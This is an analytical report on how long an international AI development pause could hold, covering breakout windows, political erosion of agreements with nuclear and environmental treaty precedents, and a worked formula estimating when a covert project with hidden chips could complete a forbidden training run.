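The assumption that compute doubles every six months is probably too pessimistic. Gan's October paper bases it on how fast the compute used to train models has grown since the early 2010s, but Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now doubles every nine months. Using the slower rate moves the end date to about month 27, which is still less than halfway through the five-year pause in Plan A.

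The main example probably assumes too weak a follower, though. The follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which is what Gan's rule for turning compute into research speed gives for a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Counts of chips sold and smuggled imply that China had roughly a seventh as much AI compute as the United States at the end of 2025, which by the same rule would put its own research at about 38% of American speed. In the paper's closest cases, 27% and 42%, the agreement ends at months 8.0 and 2.5. Chinese researchers may get less out of each chip, but an agreement between the United States and China could easily end sooner than in the main example.

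If two countries have equally advanced AI, neither has a lead to protect it. Some proposals would let countries that are behind catch up during a pause, which could produce this situation. Any secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead, so the time the other has to respond depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead took 12 months of normal progress to gain, cooperation could last until month 12.4. If it took only six, no agreement could start at Gan's figure for the cost of inspection.

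### Freezing the chip stock

The window shrinks in Gan's model only because compute grows. If governments froze the stock of chips and the model's constants stayed the same, the catch-up time would be about 15 months no matter when the breakout began. This is longer than the original 12 months because the follower would no longer gain chips while catching up. Fifteen months is well above the critical window, so in this model a chip freeze would remove the end date.

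A cap on production might work nearly as well. If factories kept producing at their present rate, measured in H100-equivalents, the stock of chips would grow about 5.6-fold in five years and tenfold in ten. A rough calculation puts the catch-up time at about nine months after five years and seven to eight months after ten, still just above 6.89 months.

Gan leaves out improvements in training methods during the pause, which a chip freeze would not stop. Suppose doubling training efficiency helps a covert project as much as doubling its chips. If efficiency tripled every year, the window would shrink almost as fast as in Gan's example, even with no new chips. If a pause held research effort constant, so that efficiency rose only 6.5-fold over five years, a chip freeze would still leave a window of nearly nine months. A production cap with the same improvement in methods would leave less than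 five months, so a cap would also need cheaper inspection or tighter limits on research.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values given to survival and control, and calls the inspection cost illustrative. The model also shares the October paper's 18-month development period and 75% risk at full speed, which Lifland and colleagues offered only "for the sake of example".

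The catastrophe risks in the scores are also milder than those in the simulations. Using the simulated risks, Gan finds that a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout. The follower would know this, so no amount of inspection could deter it. After about six months of safety research, the leader's threat to restart becomes believable, and cooperation can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, and cooperation fails almost immediately. With half the inspection cost, cooperation would last until month 5.3. In all three cases, it ends well before month 18.9.

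A breakout also might not achieve much. Gan simulates a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out a full three-year pause. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but then it has nothing left to copy and continues at 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level first, at month 39.6. A breakout therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it to attack or coerce the leader. If winning means finishing first, it doesn't matter how much time the leader has to respond to this follower.

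Another problem is how much compute a cheat would have. Gan assumes the follower can secretly run its normal programme with all the chips it has gained since the pause began. But a covert project hiding from inspectors would have only its hidden chips, and if governments tracked new chips from the factory, that stock would shrink as chips failed. The window might then stay the same or get longer, unless better methods made up for the lost chips. The shrinking window better describes a country that openly abandons the agreement and uses every chip it owns. Detection then takes no time, and the other side's response depends on how quickly it can restart.

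These problems make the dates unreliable, but they don't affect the reasoning that more compute or better methods would let a rival close the same gap in less time. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or planning an earlier restart. A forum post, *AI breakout time*, instead proposes tightening the limits to keep the time constant. It takes the idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, it proposes staying two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, such as AI that improves itself without human help, hoping that the true figure would still be at least one year if the estimate was wrong. If a better training method leaked, the overseers would lower the permitted level of capability, destroying the weights of the strongest models if necessary.

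By the post's estimate, AI was only one to two years from full self-improvement in September 2026. A margin of two to three years would therefore require governments to cut the number of chips each developer can use, give up some of the best existing models, or do both, which would make the agreement much harder to sign.

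## How political support and enforcement weaken over time

Even after rivals sign a strict agreement, a pause could fail because the politicians, inspectors and companies it depends on can lose interest or change their minds. It could fail this way even if nobody made another chip or found a better training method.

### What can weaken in months and what takes years

Companies have the most reason to ask for exemptions at the start, when they have just cancelled projects and their chips are idle. Some of their requests will be reasonable, and each exemption officials grant makes the next one harder to refuse. Promises without legal force are especially weak. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment in which AI companies' compliance with their voluntary commitments to the White House averaged 53%.

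Inspectors can lose their funding almost as quickly, since most governments set budgets a year at a time. In October 2025 a budget dispute in Congress led the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons to send home about 1,400 staff. Inspectors can also lose access. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear sites in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, it refused to let the visits resume. New START, the treaty that provided for the inspections, stayed in force until February 2026, so it went without them for almost six of its fifteen years.

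An unrelated dispute can damage an international agreement at any time. *The NPT After New York*, published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, describes how this year's conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty broke down, with most of the public blame falling on the dispute over Iran.

The danger from a change of government depends on when a pause starts and how long it lasts. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A six-month pause may fall entirely between elections, but a five-year pause always includes at least one American presidential inauguration. China has no comparable timetable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think its hesitation over treaties has more to do with strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

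Exceptions to a ban usually take years to widen. The international ban on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986, allowed countries to kill whales for science. Japan started a scientific whaling programme the next year and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled only in 2014 that the Antarctic programme Japan was then running did not qualify for the exception. A pause that permits safety research has a similar weakness, and inspectors may need years to show a pattern of abuse.

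Complacency is probably the slowest problem to develop. If a pause works, the disaster people feared doesn't happen, and voters see what they are giving up more clearly than what they have avoided. After ten years, many of the officials in charge would have had no part in the original decision and would have spent a decade using permitted AI systems that had mostly behaved well.

### A 50% chance of failure within ten years

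The AI Futures Project judges that a deal like Plan A has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Members of the team round this to 50%. One of them judges that there is about a 20% chance that a covert project will overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the other countries to act. He expects the results of a political breakdown to be only slightly better than those of a successful covert project, so he considers breakdown the larger danger.

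To apply the estimate to other lengths of pause, one has to assume something about how the risk changes over time. If the chance of failure by year ten is 50%, a simple formula for the chance that the agreement is still working after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/10)^*k*)

The yearly risk stays at about 6.7% when *k* is 1, is highest in the early years when *k* is below 1, and grows over time when *k* is above 1.

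| Chance of failure within | Six months | Five years | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls over time (*k* = 0.5) | 14% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Risk stays constant (*k* = 1) | 3% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| Risk rises over time (*k* = 2) | 0.2% | 16% | 50% | 94% |

The risk of failure might decline over time because badly made agreements tend to fail early. An agreement that survives a few years has trained inspectors and settled routines, and companies have planned their business around it. Or the risk might rise as the original alarm fades and better chips and methods make cheating more tempting. The choice of assumption matters most for a six-month pause, where the estimated risk ranges from almost nothing to about one in seven. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a halt might have to last for decades. In every row of the table, an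 agreement only as durable as the AI Futures Project expects would probably fail before then.

The risk may also be concentrated at certain times. A study of bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 found evidence that they become vulnerable when the conditions that led to them change. In the extreme case where the whole risk came from American presidential inaugurations, each would need to carry a risk of about 24% to produce 50% over ten years, since a ten-year period contains two or three. A six-month pause would then have a 24% risk if it included an inauguration and no risk otherwise, and the 3% in the table would be the risk averaged over possible start dates. A five-year pause would have a risk of 24% with one inauguration and 43% with two.

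### Two agreements that lasted 34 months

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958. They had made separate promises not to test while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva, but had no treaty or inspectors. The talks stalled, largely over how many inspections each side would have to accept. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

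The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis and days after announcing that it would. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion ever made. It almost certainly prepared for them while the moratorium was still in force. The United States tested underground within two weeks, but didn't resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union.

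The Soviet government had no need to hide its tests, so better detection would not have saved the moratorium. The United States was not ready to resume its own tests. A similar delay would shorten an AI pause considerably. In Gan's model, an agreement ends eight months sooner if the leader needs two months to restart. The three countries had more success in 1963 with a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests from outside their borders. The treaty did not ban underground tests, and it is still in force.

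Unlike the moratorium, the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 had detailed limits and intrusive inspections. It restricted Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Many limits had expiry dates. Those on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were due to end after about ten years, and those on the enrichment level after fifteen. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and gave the expiry dates as one of his reasons. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then started to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, when the deal allowed 3.67%.

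*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as having undermined it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that the negotiators deliberately made the deal a political agreement so that President Obama could conclude it without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. This also made withdrawal easy, because his successor could leave without anyone's approval.

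Both agreements lasted about 34 months, counting the Iran deal from its signature. At a constant risk of 6.7% a year, only 18% of agreements would fail that soon. The estimate could still be right, since people remember these two cases partly because they failed. But they show that an agreement between hostile powers can end well before five years, with or without good inspections.

### A pause that ended in rules and a ban that survived cheating

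In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, usually known as gain-of-function research. It also asked scientists to stop such work voluntarily, whoever funded it. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American medical research, began exempting projects within about two months. By the end of the pause, it had exempted roughly half of the twenty or so projects it had first stopped. Some of the exempted projects aimed to develop animal models for testing MERS drugs, which few people would have wanted to block.

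The pause had no fixed end date. It was meant to give officials time to write rules for reviewing such research, which took them three years. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a new review process for the riskiest proposals. The pause succeeded in producing rules, although critics thought they covered too few projects, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another halt to funding. A six-month AI pause intended to give people time to write safety rules could easily face the same delay. If the rules take three years, governments must either extend the pause five times or let development resume without them.

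The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has lasted far longer than any of these. It phased out production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in rich countries by 1996 and in the rest of the world by 2010. In May 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012 and were roughly a quarter higher than before. Other researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Chinese authorities raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

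The treaty recovered because outsiders could measure a breach without anyone's permission, and because the Chinese government had little reason to defend the factories. Substitutes for CFCs were available and affordable, and rich countries had paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to them. Exemptions also shrank over time. American farmers and food companies were allowed to use more than 9,000 tonnes of the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, and almost none a little over a decade later.

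An AI pause would have few of these advantages. Training runs leave nothing in the air for a distant station to measure, and a government might be running the illegal project itself. More than five years passed between the first extra emissions and the published warning. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay because it changes slowly, but a secret AI project with a five-year head start would probably have overtaken everyone else.

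### How long arms control agreements last

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements dating from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% provided for no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think such agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. If so, governments can't count on replacing a verified pause that collapses.

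These counts show when governments make agreements, but not how long the agreements last. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow allow a rough estimate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years before the United States left in 2002. The INF treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, lasted 31 years before it collapsed in 2019, and New START lasted 15. That is three endings in 76 combined years, or about 4% a year. At that rate, a treaty has a 33% chance of ending within ten years. But treaties can stop working properly long before they end. The United States formally accused Russia of breaking the INF treaty in 2014, and inspections under New START stopped in 2020. If those dates are treated as the endings, the ten-year chance rises to 37%.

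Three treaties are a tiny sample, but the result makes the AI Futures Project's 50% look reasonable, or perhaps slightly pessimistic for a formal treaty. News coverage also makes the record look worse than it is. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) describes twenty years in which Russia and the United States ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of treaties, but agreements that work attract much less attention. For example, few people discuss the convention that has kept the Åland Islands, between Sweden and Finland, largely demilitarised since 1922. However, no country could expect a decisive military advantage from arming those islands, while advanced AI might provide one.

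The legal form of an agreement seems to affect how long it lasts. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) compared American treaties with executive agreements, which don't need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and found that treaties lasted longer. Nyarko attributes this to the political effort needed to win the Senate's consent, which presidents are more willing to make when they are strongly committed. Part of the difference may therefore come from the kind of agreement presidents choose to submit, and putting an unpopular pause into a treaty might not make it last any longer.

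Other features of a treaty's design may have less influence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues tested whether countries were less likely to ratify agreements that had more intrusive verification, procedures for settling disputes, or many members. They found no statistically significant relationship and concluded that domestic politics was the main obstacle to ratification. They did not study whether countries later abandon the agreements they ratify, but their findings are a good reason not to expect too much from treaty design.

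### End dates and renewal

A fixed end date makes a six-month pause much easier to accept, because companies can calculate the cost and nobody has to fear a permanent ban. A fixed date causes more trouble in a five-year pause, because each side has reason to prepare for a race as the date approaches. Opponents can also argue that the agreement only postpones the danger, as critics of the Iran nuclear deal did.

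Renewal dates let governments extend a pause that is working, but each renewal could also fail and end it. If each vote had a 95% chance of success, a ten-year pause with annual renewals would have a 63% chance of passing all nine votes. With a single vote at the halfway point, the chance would be 95%. The timing of renewals also matters. The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire and soon after a change of US president. The treaty expired five years later without a successor.

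For a long pause, governments could make the limits continue by default unless the parties agree to lift them. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did something similar in 1995, when they indefinitely extended the treaty, which had taken effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. But an indefinite agreement is harder to get through a legislature, and it removes a regular occasion to ask whether the pause is still useful.

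### Limits that tighten on schedule

A compute threshold has to fall as training methods improve, and after a few years governments may be unwilling to negotiate each reduction. They could agree on a schedule at the start, when support is strongest. The Montreal Protocol uses a more flexible method, which lets its members vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list. The decision binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical does require ratification, which protects countries from obligations they never expected.

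A six-month pause is too short for either a schedule or voting to be worth much. Over five years, a schedule would be simple and predictable, but it would rest on a guess about algorithmic progress that could be wrong by a factor of thousands. Voting would allow corrections and seems the better choice for a pause of ten years or more, provided no single country has a veto, though the United States and China might both insist on one.

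### Money for inspectors

Governments could protect inspectors from annual budget disputes by funding them for the whole pause in advance. This is easy for a six-month pause and plausible for a five-year one, but few legislatures would commit twenty years of funding.

A levy on chip sales would last longer. At the rate of spending in late 2025, a 0.1% levy would raise roughly $240 million a year, more than the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget for checking nuclear material worldwide. But the levy would raise nothing if the pause stopped chip production, and otherwise it would give the inspectorate a financial interest in growing sales. A fee on each chip in use would still raise money if production stopped, but it would give owners another reason to hide chips.

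Inspectors with secure funding can still lose access, as the New START inspectors did. Monitoring equipment that keeps reporting after visits stop would help until it needed repairs.

### Penalties that countries agree on in advance

Unless governments agree on penalties in advance, they have to decide in the middle of a crisis how to punish a breach. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the INF treaty's special commission for compliance complaints proved ineffective. Domestic rules can have the same weakness. President Trump's accord with AI companies this autumn recommends independent evaluators and oversight by company boards, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the accord doesn't compel companies to adopt them.

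The Iran deal had an unusually strong penalty. If a member complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no ally of Iran could block them with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, weeks before it was due to expire. It worked as designed, but the deal had been failing for seven years by then. The deal had no equivalent penalty for the United States when it withdrew.

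*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a much harsher penalty in Plan A, the destruction of chips built after the deal, possibly with kill switches that the rival controls. That might deter a country from leaving, but it is far too drastic for a late report or a missing rack of chips, and governments tend not to carry out disproportionate threats. A five-year agreement would also need milder penalties, such as extra inspections or a temporary cut in permitted compute. A six-month pause would leave hardly any time to investigate a breach and impose any of them.

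Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could make a pact work without trust. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* is more pessimistic, arguing that a pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. It favors limits that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal weapons. Friedman's objection seems more serious for a long pause. Countries can use monitoring to check whether a rival is complying, but monitoring can't give either side a reason to keep accepting the deal as leaders, technology and the balance of power change.

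### Leaving the agreement

Countries seldom sign a long agreement that they can't leave. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes how a withdrawal clause helps win consent at home but also lets a later government undo what the agreement achieved.

The usual compromise on withdrawal is a notice period. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, which the United States gave in December 2001. The Iran deal had no withdrawal procedure, and Trump left it the same day he announced his decision. For an AI pause, the notice period should be at least as long as the other side needs to bring its training clusters back into use, and the limits should stay in force throughout that period. Six months would probably be enough. In a six-month pause, however, six months' notice would amount to a ban on leaving, so a few weeks' notice, or none, would be more realistic.

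A notice period restrains only governments that want to leave legally. The Soviet Union gave almost no notice before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and a country that had already decided to race would be unlikely to give its rival six months to prepare. National laws can offer some protection, because a new leader would have to get them repealed before companies could resume training. Friedman recommends such laws, along with narrow initial obligations and concessions that countries can reverse. Laws take time to pass, so a six-month pause would probably have to rely on executive orders and other measures under existing powers, which the next government could cancel in a day.

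## When each loophole begins to matter: a worked calculation

Better chips, better methods and hidden chips all help a covert project carry out a forbidden training run, so one formula can combine their effects. It estimates how many years into a pause the project could first start a run large enough to matter.

### The formula

A project with *N* hidden chips can perform *N* × *r* × *u* × *T* operations in one training run. Here *r* is the rated speed of each chip, *u* is the share of that speed it actually achieves, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. With today's methods, the project needs *C* operations. Each year better methods divide that requirement by *a*, while the project's own computing capacity changes by a factor of *h*. After *t* years the run is large enough if

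*N r u T* × *h*^*t* = *C* / *a*^*t*

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln[*C* / (*N r u T*)] / ln(*a h*)

The expression in square brackets is the factor by which the project falls short today, and *a h* is the factor by which that gap shrinks each year. If *a h* is 1 or less, the gap never closes.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* | Compute needed with today's methods | 10^27 FLOP | Assumed |
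| *N* | Hidden chips | 10,000 H100-equivalents | Assumed |
| *r* | Rated speed of one chip | 10^15 FLOP per second | Measured |
| *u* | Utilisation | 40% | Assumed |
| *T* | Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | Assumed |
| *a* | Yearly gain from better methods | 1.5, 3 or 10 | Estimated, with wide disagreement |
| *h* | Yearly change in hidden capacity | 1 (no change) | Assumed |

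The three values of *a* come from the research on algorithmic progress, and 10,000 chips is about the smallest site that satellites reliably find.

The value of *C* is harder to choose. A reasonable minimum is the size of the largest training runs so far, because a smaller run would probably add little to the models people can already use during a pause. Bhatia (2026) estimates in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, almost fifty times as much as GPT-4. This is an outsider's estimate, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

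OpenAI did disclose that Astra was its largest run and used more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip were as fast as 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's B300 is, and ran at 40% of its rated speed, 100,000 of them would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. Both Bhatia's estimate and a 100-day run therefore look plausible.

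### Two covert projects

In 100 days, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than GPT-4's training took, but a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need 29 times as much.

A much larger project might have 500,000 chips. That is about 1% of a world stock of 50 million, the share an inventory would miss if it found 99% of chips. One organisation would probably struggle to gather them all. If it succeeded, it could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so it could start a run larger than Astra's as soon as the pause began. It is therefore more useful to ask when this project could manage a run equivalent to 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Astra's. That is the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 projection of how large a run the supply of chips would allow by 2030.

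| Yearly gain from better methods | 10,000 chips reach 10^27 | 500,000 chips reach 10^29 | 10,000 chips reach 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8.3 years | 10 years | 19.7 years |
| 3-fold | 3.1 years | 3.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |

These are starting dates, and the model would be ready about three months later. A six-month pause ends before any of them. A five-year pause is long enough for the smaller project to match Astra unless methods improve at about the slowest of the three rates, and a ten-year pause is long enough at all three.

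Matching Astra would not by itself put a country ahead, since Astra would still be in use. The 10^29 columns are a better guide to when a covert project could get far ahead of everyone else. At threefold progress, finding all but 10,000 of the 500,000 hidden chips would delay that point from 3.7 years to 7.3 years.

Without a pause, the industry would reach the equivalent of 10^29 in about 1.7 years if training runs kept growing about fivefold a year and methods improved threefold a year. A pause that left one covert project with 500,000 chips would therefore delay such a model by only about two years, and that project might be the only one to have it.

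### Which inputs change the date most

The formula uses the logarithm of the project's shortfall, so even large errors in the number of chips change the date only moderately if methods improve quickly. Having ten times as many chips brings the date forward by 5.7 years if methods improve 1.5-fold a year, but by only one year if they improve tenfold a year.

| Change to the example with 10,000 chips and 10^27 FLOP | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold |
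|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 100,000 chips, or a requirement of 10^26 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 chips, or a requirement of 10^28 | 14.0 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Each chip achieves its full rated speed | 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Chips fail at random after three years on average | 47 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Hidden stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Chip failures matter much only if methods improve slowly. At 1.5-fold progress they almost cancel the gains, and the date moves from 8.3 years to 47. At threefold progress they add little more than a year. The last row shows what could happen if new chips leaked to the project and its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the computing power sold each quarter has grown since 2024. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing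 capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the project's stock grew at that rate, the dates would be 2.1, 1.5 and 1.0 years. Either rate is a strong reason to track chips from the factory.

The rate of algorithmic progress has the largest effect over the range of values researchers consider plausible, and a pause would change that rate. If annual research effort stayed constant and doubling all past research doubled efficiency, the 10,000-chip project would need about 25 years before a 100-day run could close a 29-fold gap. At the highest published estimate of the return to research, it would need 4.4 years.

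Utilisation explains an apparent disagreement about how long the smallest monitored clusters would take to break the rules. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the size at which its proposed monitoring begins, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That implies that each chip actually performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, which an H100 can do with a less precise number format that roughly doubles its speed. At 40% of 10^15 FLOP per second, the same 16 chips would need about five years.

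MIRI says that a 730-day run would be longer than any before it and that inspectors might detect it, but concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 reliably. So one such cluster could break the limit in the second year of a long pause or not until the end of the fifth, depending on how efficiently its owner used it.

### Longer pauses allow longer training runs

Even without better methods, a project that ran 10,000 chips for five years would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's training took. The chips would reach 10^27 FLOP in just under eight years if none failed.

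Companies rarely train for so long, because a rival that starts later with better methods and newer chips may finish first. But runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in their size since 2018 to extra training time. A covert project also has to choose between starting early and waiting for better methods. For a run of length *T*, one more day of training adds a fraction 1/*T* to the total compute, while one more day of waiting improves the methods by a fraction ln *a*, with both measured per day. The project finishes earliest when these two gains are equal, which happens when the run lasts 1/ln *a*.

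| Yearly gain from better methods | Best length for the run | Finish with the best length | Finish with a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Long training runs therefore help most when methods improve slowly, and a good pause would try to slow that improvement. Long runs also make the 25-year figure above much less reassuring. With research effort held constant, the project could wait 1.8 years, train for 2.7 years and finish after about 4.5 years. If its chips failed after six years on average, it would need about seven years.

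No company is known to have trained a model for anywhere near that long, and small errors early in such a run could waste years of work. But a covert project that can't get more chips may have no better option. Inspectors who assume it will train for only a few months could overestimate how much time they have by several years.

### Where proposals set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten list the compute thresholds in four proposals for international agreements. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would set the threshold at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both propose 10^27.

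The formula also shows how long each limit would keep legal models behind the present frontier. This is the time it would take for methods to improve enough to make the largest legal run as good as Astra's.

| Proposal | Ban above | Monitoring or licences from | Years until a legal run could match Astra, at 1.5-, 3- and 10-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 17, 6.3 and 3 |
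| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | 11, 4.2 and 2 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Already possible |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Already possible |

When Miotti and colleagues published their proposal in April 2025, a limit of 10^27 allowed several times more training than any known model had received. The first model above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, was two months old, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The most heavily trained models reached the limit within about a year and a half. If governments adopted it now, developers could still train more models of Astra's size, and any improvement in methods would let those models surpass Astra.

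Both of the 10^27 proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP per second, the rated speed of 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would ban those above 10^20. A cluster at the lower limit would need at least 3.2 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit is much stricter than the limit on total compute in a six-month pause, but less strict in a five-year one. A cluster at the higher limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in as little as 116 days, so that speed limit adds little protection even in a short pause.

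MIRI's main reason for its unusually low limit is that nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take. Researchers can forecast how much better a larger model will predict text, but only if methods and data stay the same, and it is hard to infer the model's abilities from that. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. It also thinks that current models may already be close to dangerous abilities. Developers have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI has announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

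MIRI set its threshold of 10^24 FLOP below the frontier partly to allow for delay. It imagined that an agreement would take effect one to two years after it wrote the proposal. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve as much as a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the original methods, enough to match or surpass DeepSeek-R1.

Scher and colleagues would let authorities approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and MIRI suggests that monitors allow only methods that existed before the agreement. If that worked, only runs below 10^22 could use new discoveries unnoticed, and at threefold progress they would take 10.5 years to match Astra. The rule would be hard to enforce, because monitors would have to recognise new methods that their inventors had strong reasons to disguise.

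MIRI acknowledges that higher limits are easier to police, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000, but it gives this little weight. One reader objected that politicians would think the limit extreme. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those above 10^26. Those laws give developers extra duties but leave the training legal, so the comparison shows how politically ambitious MIRI's proposal is but doesn't show that the number is wrong. Another reader asked what would happen if training a superintelligence took only 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 can perform that much computation in about 28 hours, so no inspectorate could enforce a limit that low.

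Ordinary regulators may have reason to raise a compute threshold over time, but during a long pause the threshold has to fall to keep capabilities where they are. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows that more than 30 models had already passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds. Raising them is reasonable for a regulator who wants to concentrate on a few leading companies.

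### What the formula leaves out

*C* usually counts only the final training run. As Epoch AI points out, developers also spend heavily on experiments, and OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who calls experiments essential before a long and costly run. If a covert project with 10,000 chips used nine tenths of its compute for experiments, it would have the equivalent of only 1,000 chips for the final run and would reach 10^27 after 14, 5.2 or 2.5 years. Published methods would spare it some of these experiments.

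The size of a training run is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A covert project could therefore reach 10^27 and still have a mediocre model, or build a capable one with much less.

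A shortage of text could limit a very large training run. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text. By a common rule of thumb, developers use about 20 tokens of text for each weight in a model. An ordinary run of 10^29 FLOP would therefore need nearly 600 trillion tokens, or over 400 trillion words. That is most of the text on the web, and much of it is not worth training on. An ordinary run of 10^27 FLOP would need about a tenth as much. Better methods would also reduce the amount of text needed, and a government could collect text before a pause began.

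Skilled staff may be scarcer than chips. The formula treats 10,000 chips as equally useful to anyone, but a government without experienced researchers could waste most of the chips' computing time. Each new recruit is also another person who might talk to inspectors. Nobody has good figures for either effect.

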